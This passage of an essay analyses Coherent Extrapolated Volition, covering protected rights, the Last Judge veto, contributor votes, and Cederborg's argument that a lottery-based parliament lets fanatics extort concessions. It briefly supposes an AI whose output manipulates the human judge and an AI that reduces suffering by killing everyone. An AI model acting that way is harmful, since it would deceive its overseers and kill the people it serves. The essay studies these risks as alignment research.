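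This reply treats two very different impositions as equivalent. If 80 of the 100 people want to enslave the other 20, programmers who build in a right not to be enslaved do impose something on the 80. But if they leave that right out, the 80 will impose slavery on the 20, which is far worse than having to live without slaves. Yudkowsky conceded part of this, saying that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion.

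Yudkowsky's better argument against writing a list of protected rights is that programmers make mistakes. He guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. If each right independently has a 70% chance of being sound, a list of ten has less than a 3% chance of containing no mistakes. The al-Qaeda programmers in his thought experiment, who also fear their own mistakes, would sharply advise him against writing such a list. The risk of mistakes is a strong objection to a long list, but a much weaker one to a single narrow rule, such as a ban on taking away anyone's say.

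Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would put a bill of rights into the successor to the first procedure, and might even make it binding on every later system. He wanted everyone, rather than the programmers, to write it. But this approach doesn't protect the 20 people if the other 80 decline to write one.

### Starting with the group or with each person

Rovner's libertarianism suggests an AI that serves each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a group can switch to this arrangement later, but separate individuals can't switch back to acting as a group. He said he would start with individuals if the only possible change were from individuals to a group.

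A design based on individuals also has to define "individual" at the start and keep that definition forever. Suppose Ana's mother has advanced Alzheimer's disease. An AI that extrapolated the mother alone might find that she had no wish to recover, and leave her as she was. A collective procedure could also consider Ana's wish to have her mother back. It could decide later whether to count chimpanzees, or whether a six-year-old has to grow up before choosing what kind of mind to become.

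Yudkowsky also doubted that people should want complete protection from one another. He had once believed that nobody should affect anyone else without consent, even slightly, but he came to think that removing all such effects would remove much of human nature, including some of its good parts.

But a collective procedure can make changes that nobody can undo. If the 80 take away the votes of the 20, the 20 can't vote to get them back. Starting with individuals would still let people agree to pool their decisions, but they couldn't bind anyone who refused or change who counts as a person. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to leave the definition of a person to the group, but not to leave everyone's say unprotected. The higher threshold for successors that people can't replace would give the 20 some protection, though programmers would have to write that threshold in too.

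### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky did allow one safeguard that involves no list of rights. People could stop the AI but not steer it. The programmers could appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who could approve or reject the predicted outcome but not ask for changes. The programmers could also refuse to take part, or vote to shut the AI down, at any point before they set it irrevocably in motion.

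The judge's job is difficult because good futures may look horrifying, and the judge has to tell them apart from real atrocities. Yudkowsky imagined showing Americans of 1800 what their country would be like in 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended. But even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He was sure that something about any future, however good, would horrify us in the same way.

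Yudkowsky suggested a case in which it would be hard to tell. Extrapolated humanity decides to let infants develop in whatever direction their own minds take them, rather than grow into ordinary people. The judge sees weeping parents and reads wise philosophical arguments that this is right. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, but he thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get some of the answers wrong.

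Arbital illustrates the problem with ancient Greeks who build a CEV. If they look at the result, they may be horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle, and override it. If they refuse to look on principle, an error they would have noticed could turn the world into paperclips. As a compromise, Yudkowsky suggests that one volunteer look and answer only yes or no. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only that they have failed. Even looking could be dangerous, because the predicted future might contain something that manipulates the viewer's mind.

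The judge's power stays small only if the programmers rarely try again. If they could change the procedure after every refusal, they would be using the off switch to steer the outcome. The judge also protects minorities only from visible harms. A future in which 80 people had quietly disenfranchised 20 might look pleasant, especially if the 20 had grown up not to mind.

### When a minority cares more

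A minority may not need special protection if it cares much more about an issue than the majority does. Arbital gives the example of animal-rights activists, who Yudkowsky thinks would not have to seize control of a CEV to stop it from harming animals. Once a superintelligence can provide for everyone, most people would gain very little from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly opposed the harm should be able to prevent it.

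The illustrative score of strength times clarity shows how this might work. Suppose 95 of the 100 people slightly prefer meat from caged animals, with a strength of 0.1, while the other five want to abolish the cages, with a strength of 4. If everyone's wishes are perfectly clear, the preference for caged meat scores 9.5 and the opposition scores 20, so the animals are protected even though 95% of people lean the other way.

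This works only because the majority barely cares. Suppose instead that 90 people each wish, with a strength of 3, to be a God-Emperor ruling over artificial people whom they could hurt as they pleased. Their total score is 270. The other ten would need a strength of more than 27 each to outweigh them, and the artificial people aren't counted. Requiring more support to approve the plan than to block it would help the ten, but the 90 could still prevail if they wanted the plan badly enough.

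### Delegates who might become dictator

Arbital also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Muehlhauser and Williamson applied to many versions of one person. Applied to CEV, the model gives every person a delegate who bargains and votes for them, saving influence for the questions that matter most to that person. The five activists' delegates could give way on other questions in return for votes against cages.

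The delegates need some idea of what will happen if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, explains that they have to bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that an option with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning. The AI doesn't actually hold the lottery, but making the delegates bargain as if it would is meant to stop a majority from ignoring everyone else.

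Suppose 60 people want plan A and 40 want plan B. Each plan is worth 10 to each person who wants it and nothing to the others. A compromise would be worth 7 to everybody. Under majority rule, the 60 would choose A. But if everyone bargains as if a lottery would pick A with a 60% chance and B with a 40% chance, the 60 can expect only 0.6 × 10 = 6 each, and the 40 can expect 0.4 × 10 = 4 each. Everyone does better with the compromise, so they all vote for it.

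The lottery has a disastrous effect if somebody wants to hurt people. Suppose 99 of the 100 people want a future worth +1 to each of them, while one person, the consistent fanatic, wants a future worth −100 to each of the others. In the lottery, the 99 can expect:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

The others would therefore be better off accepting an outcome worth nothing to them. The fanatic's delegate could demand that the AI use every resource the fanatic's way, in return for doing no harm, and the others would have reason to agree. They might negotiate something better, but they can no longer count on it. The fanatic also has to prefer the deal. One who also wanted a few galaxies would probably take it, but one who wanted only other people's loss would hold out for slightly more harm.

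The result depends on both the number of people who wish harm and the amount of harm they have in mind:

| Share who wish harm | Value of that harm to each other person | What the others can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 |
| 1% | −200 | −1.01 |
| 1% | −10,000 | −99.01 |
| 0.1% | −10,000 | about −9 |

In Cederborg's version, a few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment a superintelligence can devise. They would give up a small chance of this for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates agree to the lesser punishment because they fear a small chance of the worst one more. The lesser punishment could still be appalling, because a clever enough AI could always think of something so much worse that, by comparison, the heretics would seem almost indifferent between the lesser punishment and the future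 they wanted.

This parliament therefore gives more influence to people who want to hurt others. In the discussion of his post, Cederborg imagines two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who sound the same in public. Todd wants to end suffering, while Jeff wants other people to have the right morality and would want to punish them if they thought it over and still ate meat. Jeff would get far more influence than Todd, because Jeff's delegate can threaten people. So the activists could lose their safeguard to whoever on their side most wants to punish others.

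Some heretics might also betray the others. Cederborg supposes that half the heretics would be willing to convert, and that the fanatics would spare them in return for their delegates' votes. Those delegates would then vote to let the AI hurt the other half.

Several readers doubted that this would matter in practice. One thought that people who favour eternal torture are confused, and guessed that none would still favour it after reflection. The same reader suggested that future minds might be able to feel as much happiness as suffering. If so, the future that the 99 wanted could be worth +100 instead of +1. They could then expect 99 − 1 = 98 from the lottery, and the fanatic could extort very little.

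Cederborg replied that the rule would still give the largest bonus to whoever most wanted to hurt others, in any group, religious or not. Another reader pointed out that the problem could arise among five people sharing a cake if one were a sadist. Cederborg is right about the rule. Extrapolation may well remove people's cruelty, but a designer would have to be very confident that it does before relying on this parliament.

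### What Yudkowsky conceded

In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg's point was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He said that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

He conceded only the starting point, and changing it would remove this particular threat. If the delegates assumed that the AI would do nothing when they disagreed, the 99 would start from 0 and refuse anything worse. But this would favour the status quo, including forced labour, and let any delegate block a change everyone else wanted. Cederborg warns that without the lottery or an alternative, even a narrow majority could do anything it liked to everyone else.

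In *A short summary of what I have been posting about on LessWrong* (2024), Cederborg says that the problem went unnoticed for more than a decade. Cederborg seems to be counting from 2009, when Bostrom described the parliament in a blog post about moral theories. The Arbital page that applied it to CEV dates from 2016, so the mistake survived there for about seven years. That is still worrying, because one line of arithmetic is enough to show the flaw. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis*, Cederborg and Chi (2024) argue that researchers should examine such goals well before anyone can implement them, and that no project was dedicated to this work. Chi mainly helped to clarify the argument and notes that she disagrees with some of the details.

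This kind of analysis would still be needed even with an off switch. In his replies to readers, Cederborg gives the example of an AI that aims to reduce suffering and would do so by killing everyone. A Last Judge might stop it in time, but building it would still be a bad idea.

### A say over wishes about you

Cederborg suggests adding a rule to the parliament to stop fanatics from extorting concessions. The AI would count a wish about a person only if the wish showed concern for that person's well-being or the person approved of counting it. The fanatic's wish to punish Steve would then be excluded before the bargaining began, so the fanatic's delegate would have nothing to threaten Steve with.

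This attractive rule depends on what makes a wish "about" somebody. Fred might want the AI to stop Steve from attacking him. That wish is about Steve but shows no particular concern for him, and he might well object to it. To keep it, the AI would need to read it as a wish about Fred. The 20 settled opponents of ending ageing want each generation to make way for the next, including neighbours who would rather stay alive. If the AI treated this as a wish about the neighbours, it would drop the wish, and everyone would decide for themselves whether to age. Many readers would welcome that result, but it is very close to the libertarianism that Yudkowsky declined to build in.

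The rule also doesn't protect anyone whose volition the AI does not extrapolate. Unlike Steve, who can refuse to be a slave, the artificial people whom the 90 would-be God-Emperors plan to create can't refuse anything, because they don't exist yet.

Cederborg goes further and argues that every version of CEV is dangerous to ordinary people, because each person has only a tiny influence over which wishes about them the AI adopts. This seems too strong, since under the 2004 definition, 99 people who clearly and strongly object to being tortured would easily outweigh one fanatic. But the objection is sound when the people who wish harm are a large majority, or when the victims are few. Cederborg describes people's influence over the adoption of wishes about them as necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

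### Three stages and two vetoes

Arbital has a remedy for the God-Emperors, under the heading "'Selfish bastards' problem". Suppose Fred pays for the AI, Grace builds it, and Evelyn decides not to oppose it. They plan to give everyone an equal say, but then wonder about the other 90% of humanity. If those people would choose a world full of artificial slaves, even after the best possible extrapolation, most of the reasons for sharing control with them disappear. Sharing control may be fair to them, but it is terribly unfair to the slaves. Leaving them out would not betray any supporters, because they did not support the project. The contributors also cannot see the result as coming from wiser judgement than their own.

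Arbital suggests that the AI proceed as follows:

1. It extrapolates everyone and works out their CEV, but does not act on it yet.
2. It extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They vote yes or no on the first result. If they say yes, the AI acts on it.
3. If they say no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards the parts of people that, if they had unchecked power, would neither consult others nor care about their welfare. The contributors vote on this fallback too. If they say no again, the AI shuts down safely.

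The AI also removes certain thoughts from the people it extrapolates. In the first stage, it removes any worry about the coming vote, because otherwise people might adjust their wishes to get past the vote, and the contributors would influence the result before they had voted. The contributors may reject the first result only if they judge it too horrible to allow, not merely because they expect to like the fallback better.

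This vote resembles a Last Judge made up of extrapolated people. That partly answers the worry about Americans in 1800, because contributors who had learned and thought for many more years would be less likely to mistake a harmless change for an atrocity. But if the AI extrapolated people badly, it would extrapolate the contributors badly too, and they might approve of something dreadful that a living judge could notice. Because the two checks catch different mistakes, a careful designer might want both.

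The fallback is a filter that removes parts of people because of how they would treat others, not because of errors. The AI would discard part of a would-be God-Emperor even if his facts are right and his wishes are consistent. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude malicious preferences, but from the beginning. Here the AI does it only after the contributors have rejected what everyone wanted, and it removes parts of people instead of whole people. The God-Emperor's wish for safe streets would still count if it came from a part of him that cares about his neighbours.

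Yudkowsky's justification is a kind of poetic justice. If someone demands that the AI include the part of them that would ignore everyone else, the contributors can ask why they shouldn't ignore that part. Someone who thinks it is fine to disregard others has no grounds to complain about being disregarded. The fallback is meant to be the smallest filter that excludes such parts.

The argument is a good answer to the God-Emperor, but it doesn't settle who counts as "others". If the word includes artificial people, the filter removes the wish to own them. If it includes chickens, the filter might remove some of nearly everybody's wishes. The contributors would have to choose, as they would in writing a bill of rights. The test could also exclude an infant, who might not think of consulting anybody if extrapolated only from its present mind. A fanatic who sincerely believed that pain saves souls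 could pass by claiming to care about other people's welfare.

### Do contributors deserve a veto?

The contributors' veto is easier to defend than a larger share of the vote would be. They could have refused to build the AI, and Yudkowsky argues that fairness does not oblige them to run something they would regret having built. A veto lets them keep the option of refusing a little longer, without letting them choose the future they would like best.

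The contributors still have real power. With three possible outcomes (everyone's CEV, the fallback and a shutdown), they could have as much influence over the future as Yudkowsky allowed programmers who had three tries. If another project is about to release a dangerous AI, a shutdown could also result in everyone dying, including people the contributors never asked.

It is also unclear how to weight the contributors' votes. Arbital suggests a mix of what people did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did out of what they could have done. Suppose Fred gives a million dollars out of a billion, while Grace gives ten years of her life. Grace has contributed far more by the last measure, but Fred might rank higher by the first if his money made the project possible. Weighting by money would let rich people buy a veto over everyone's future. Since the vote is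 only meant to block horrible outcomes, a designer could give every contributor one vote, or add people chosen at random from the rest of the population. A random sample of decent people should be able to recognize an outcome too horrible to allow. But if 90% of people are selfish, most of the sample will be selfish too, and that is the only case in which the contributors need their own veto.

Merely disappointing outcomes might also pass the vote. The deal between the 99 and the fanatic could leave the 99 with an outcome that involves no torture but is worth nothing to them. Contributors who are allowed to object only to horrors might approve it, and the AI would then never reach the fallback that removes the fanatic's threat.

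### Negotiating over what people say they want

The reader who found the word "coherent" alarming suggested replacing "coherent extrapolated volition" with "collective expressed volition", in which people would say what they wanted and negotiate. An AI would not have to predict what people will want in 1,000 years, because it could wait and ask them. The reader expected many people to fear that an AI would dismiss their values as incoherent. They might form a coalition, take control of whatever organisation was building the AI, and insist on collective expressed volition instead.

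On this view, differences between people make a bargain possible, and the main obstacle is misunderstanding, which AI could help to reduce. Some of the 20 settled opponents of ending ageing might accept it in return for a limit on births, or for a region where people went on ageing as before. An AI that only compared scores might never find such an arrangement. People could also read the terms and refuse them, and nobody would have to decide how Fred's units of happiness compare with Steve's.

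Another reader asked why people with very different values would concede more in a negotiation than under CEV. A further reply was that if people's wishes conflict, some wishes will go unmet either way, and CEV and negotiation are just different ways of deciding which. That is correct, but the choice of method matters a great deal, because people with better alternatives get more in a negotiation.

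A bargain that starts from what each side could take by force favors the stronger side. Suppose Fred and Steve have ten acres to divide. If they can't agree, Fred will take eight by force, Steve will keep one, and the fighting will ruin the tenth. If they avoid the fight and split the saved acre evenly, Fred gets 8.5 acres and Steve gets 1.5. Steve is better off than he would be without a deal, but he doesn't have an equal say. A reader of Cederborg's post applied the same reasoning to governments, arguing that a powerful state will accept a deal on AI only if it prefers the deal to acting alone, and that a strong group might find it easier to kill a minority that disagreed and then negotiate with everyone else.

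Real negotiation therefore has much the same weakness as the parliament, because what people get in both depends on what would happen without a deal. The lottery at least gives everyone the same chance of becoming dictator, whereas in real life the people with weapons have most of that chance.

If people negotiate over their expressed wishes, the AI also no longer corrects their mistakes. The 25 people who wrongly thought they would spend centuries frail and in bed would bargain hard to prevent an end to ageing. If they succeeded, they would grow old to avoid something that was never going to happen. Negotiators could learn from one another, but the process wouldn't require it. If the AI extrapolated people first and had the extrapolated versions negotiate, the result would be a parliament again, and it would need a better starting point than the lottery.

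Groups may have more room to negotiate over the choice of procedure. Arbital compares CEV to an agreement between two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither will let the other write his figure into an AI, and neither wants a figure halfway between. But both might accept an AI that weighed the evidence, because each expects the evidence to prove him right. They can agree on this more easily before anybody knows the answer. Similarly, groups with different values could agree to use CEV, or a rival procedure, before they know who would gain.

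Infants, uncontacted tribes and people with severe dementia can't take part in a negotiation, because they have nothing to offer and no way to threaten anyone. CEV would count them anyway. In a negotiation, they would depend on other people to use up some of their own influence protecting them, and someone with little influence might have to choose between protecting a stranger's child and protecting their own.
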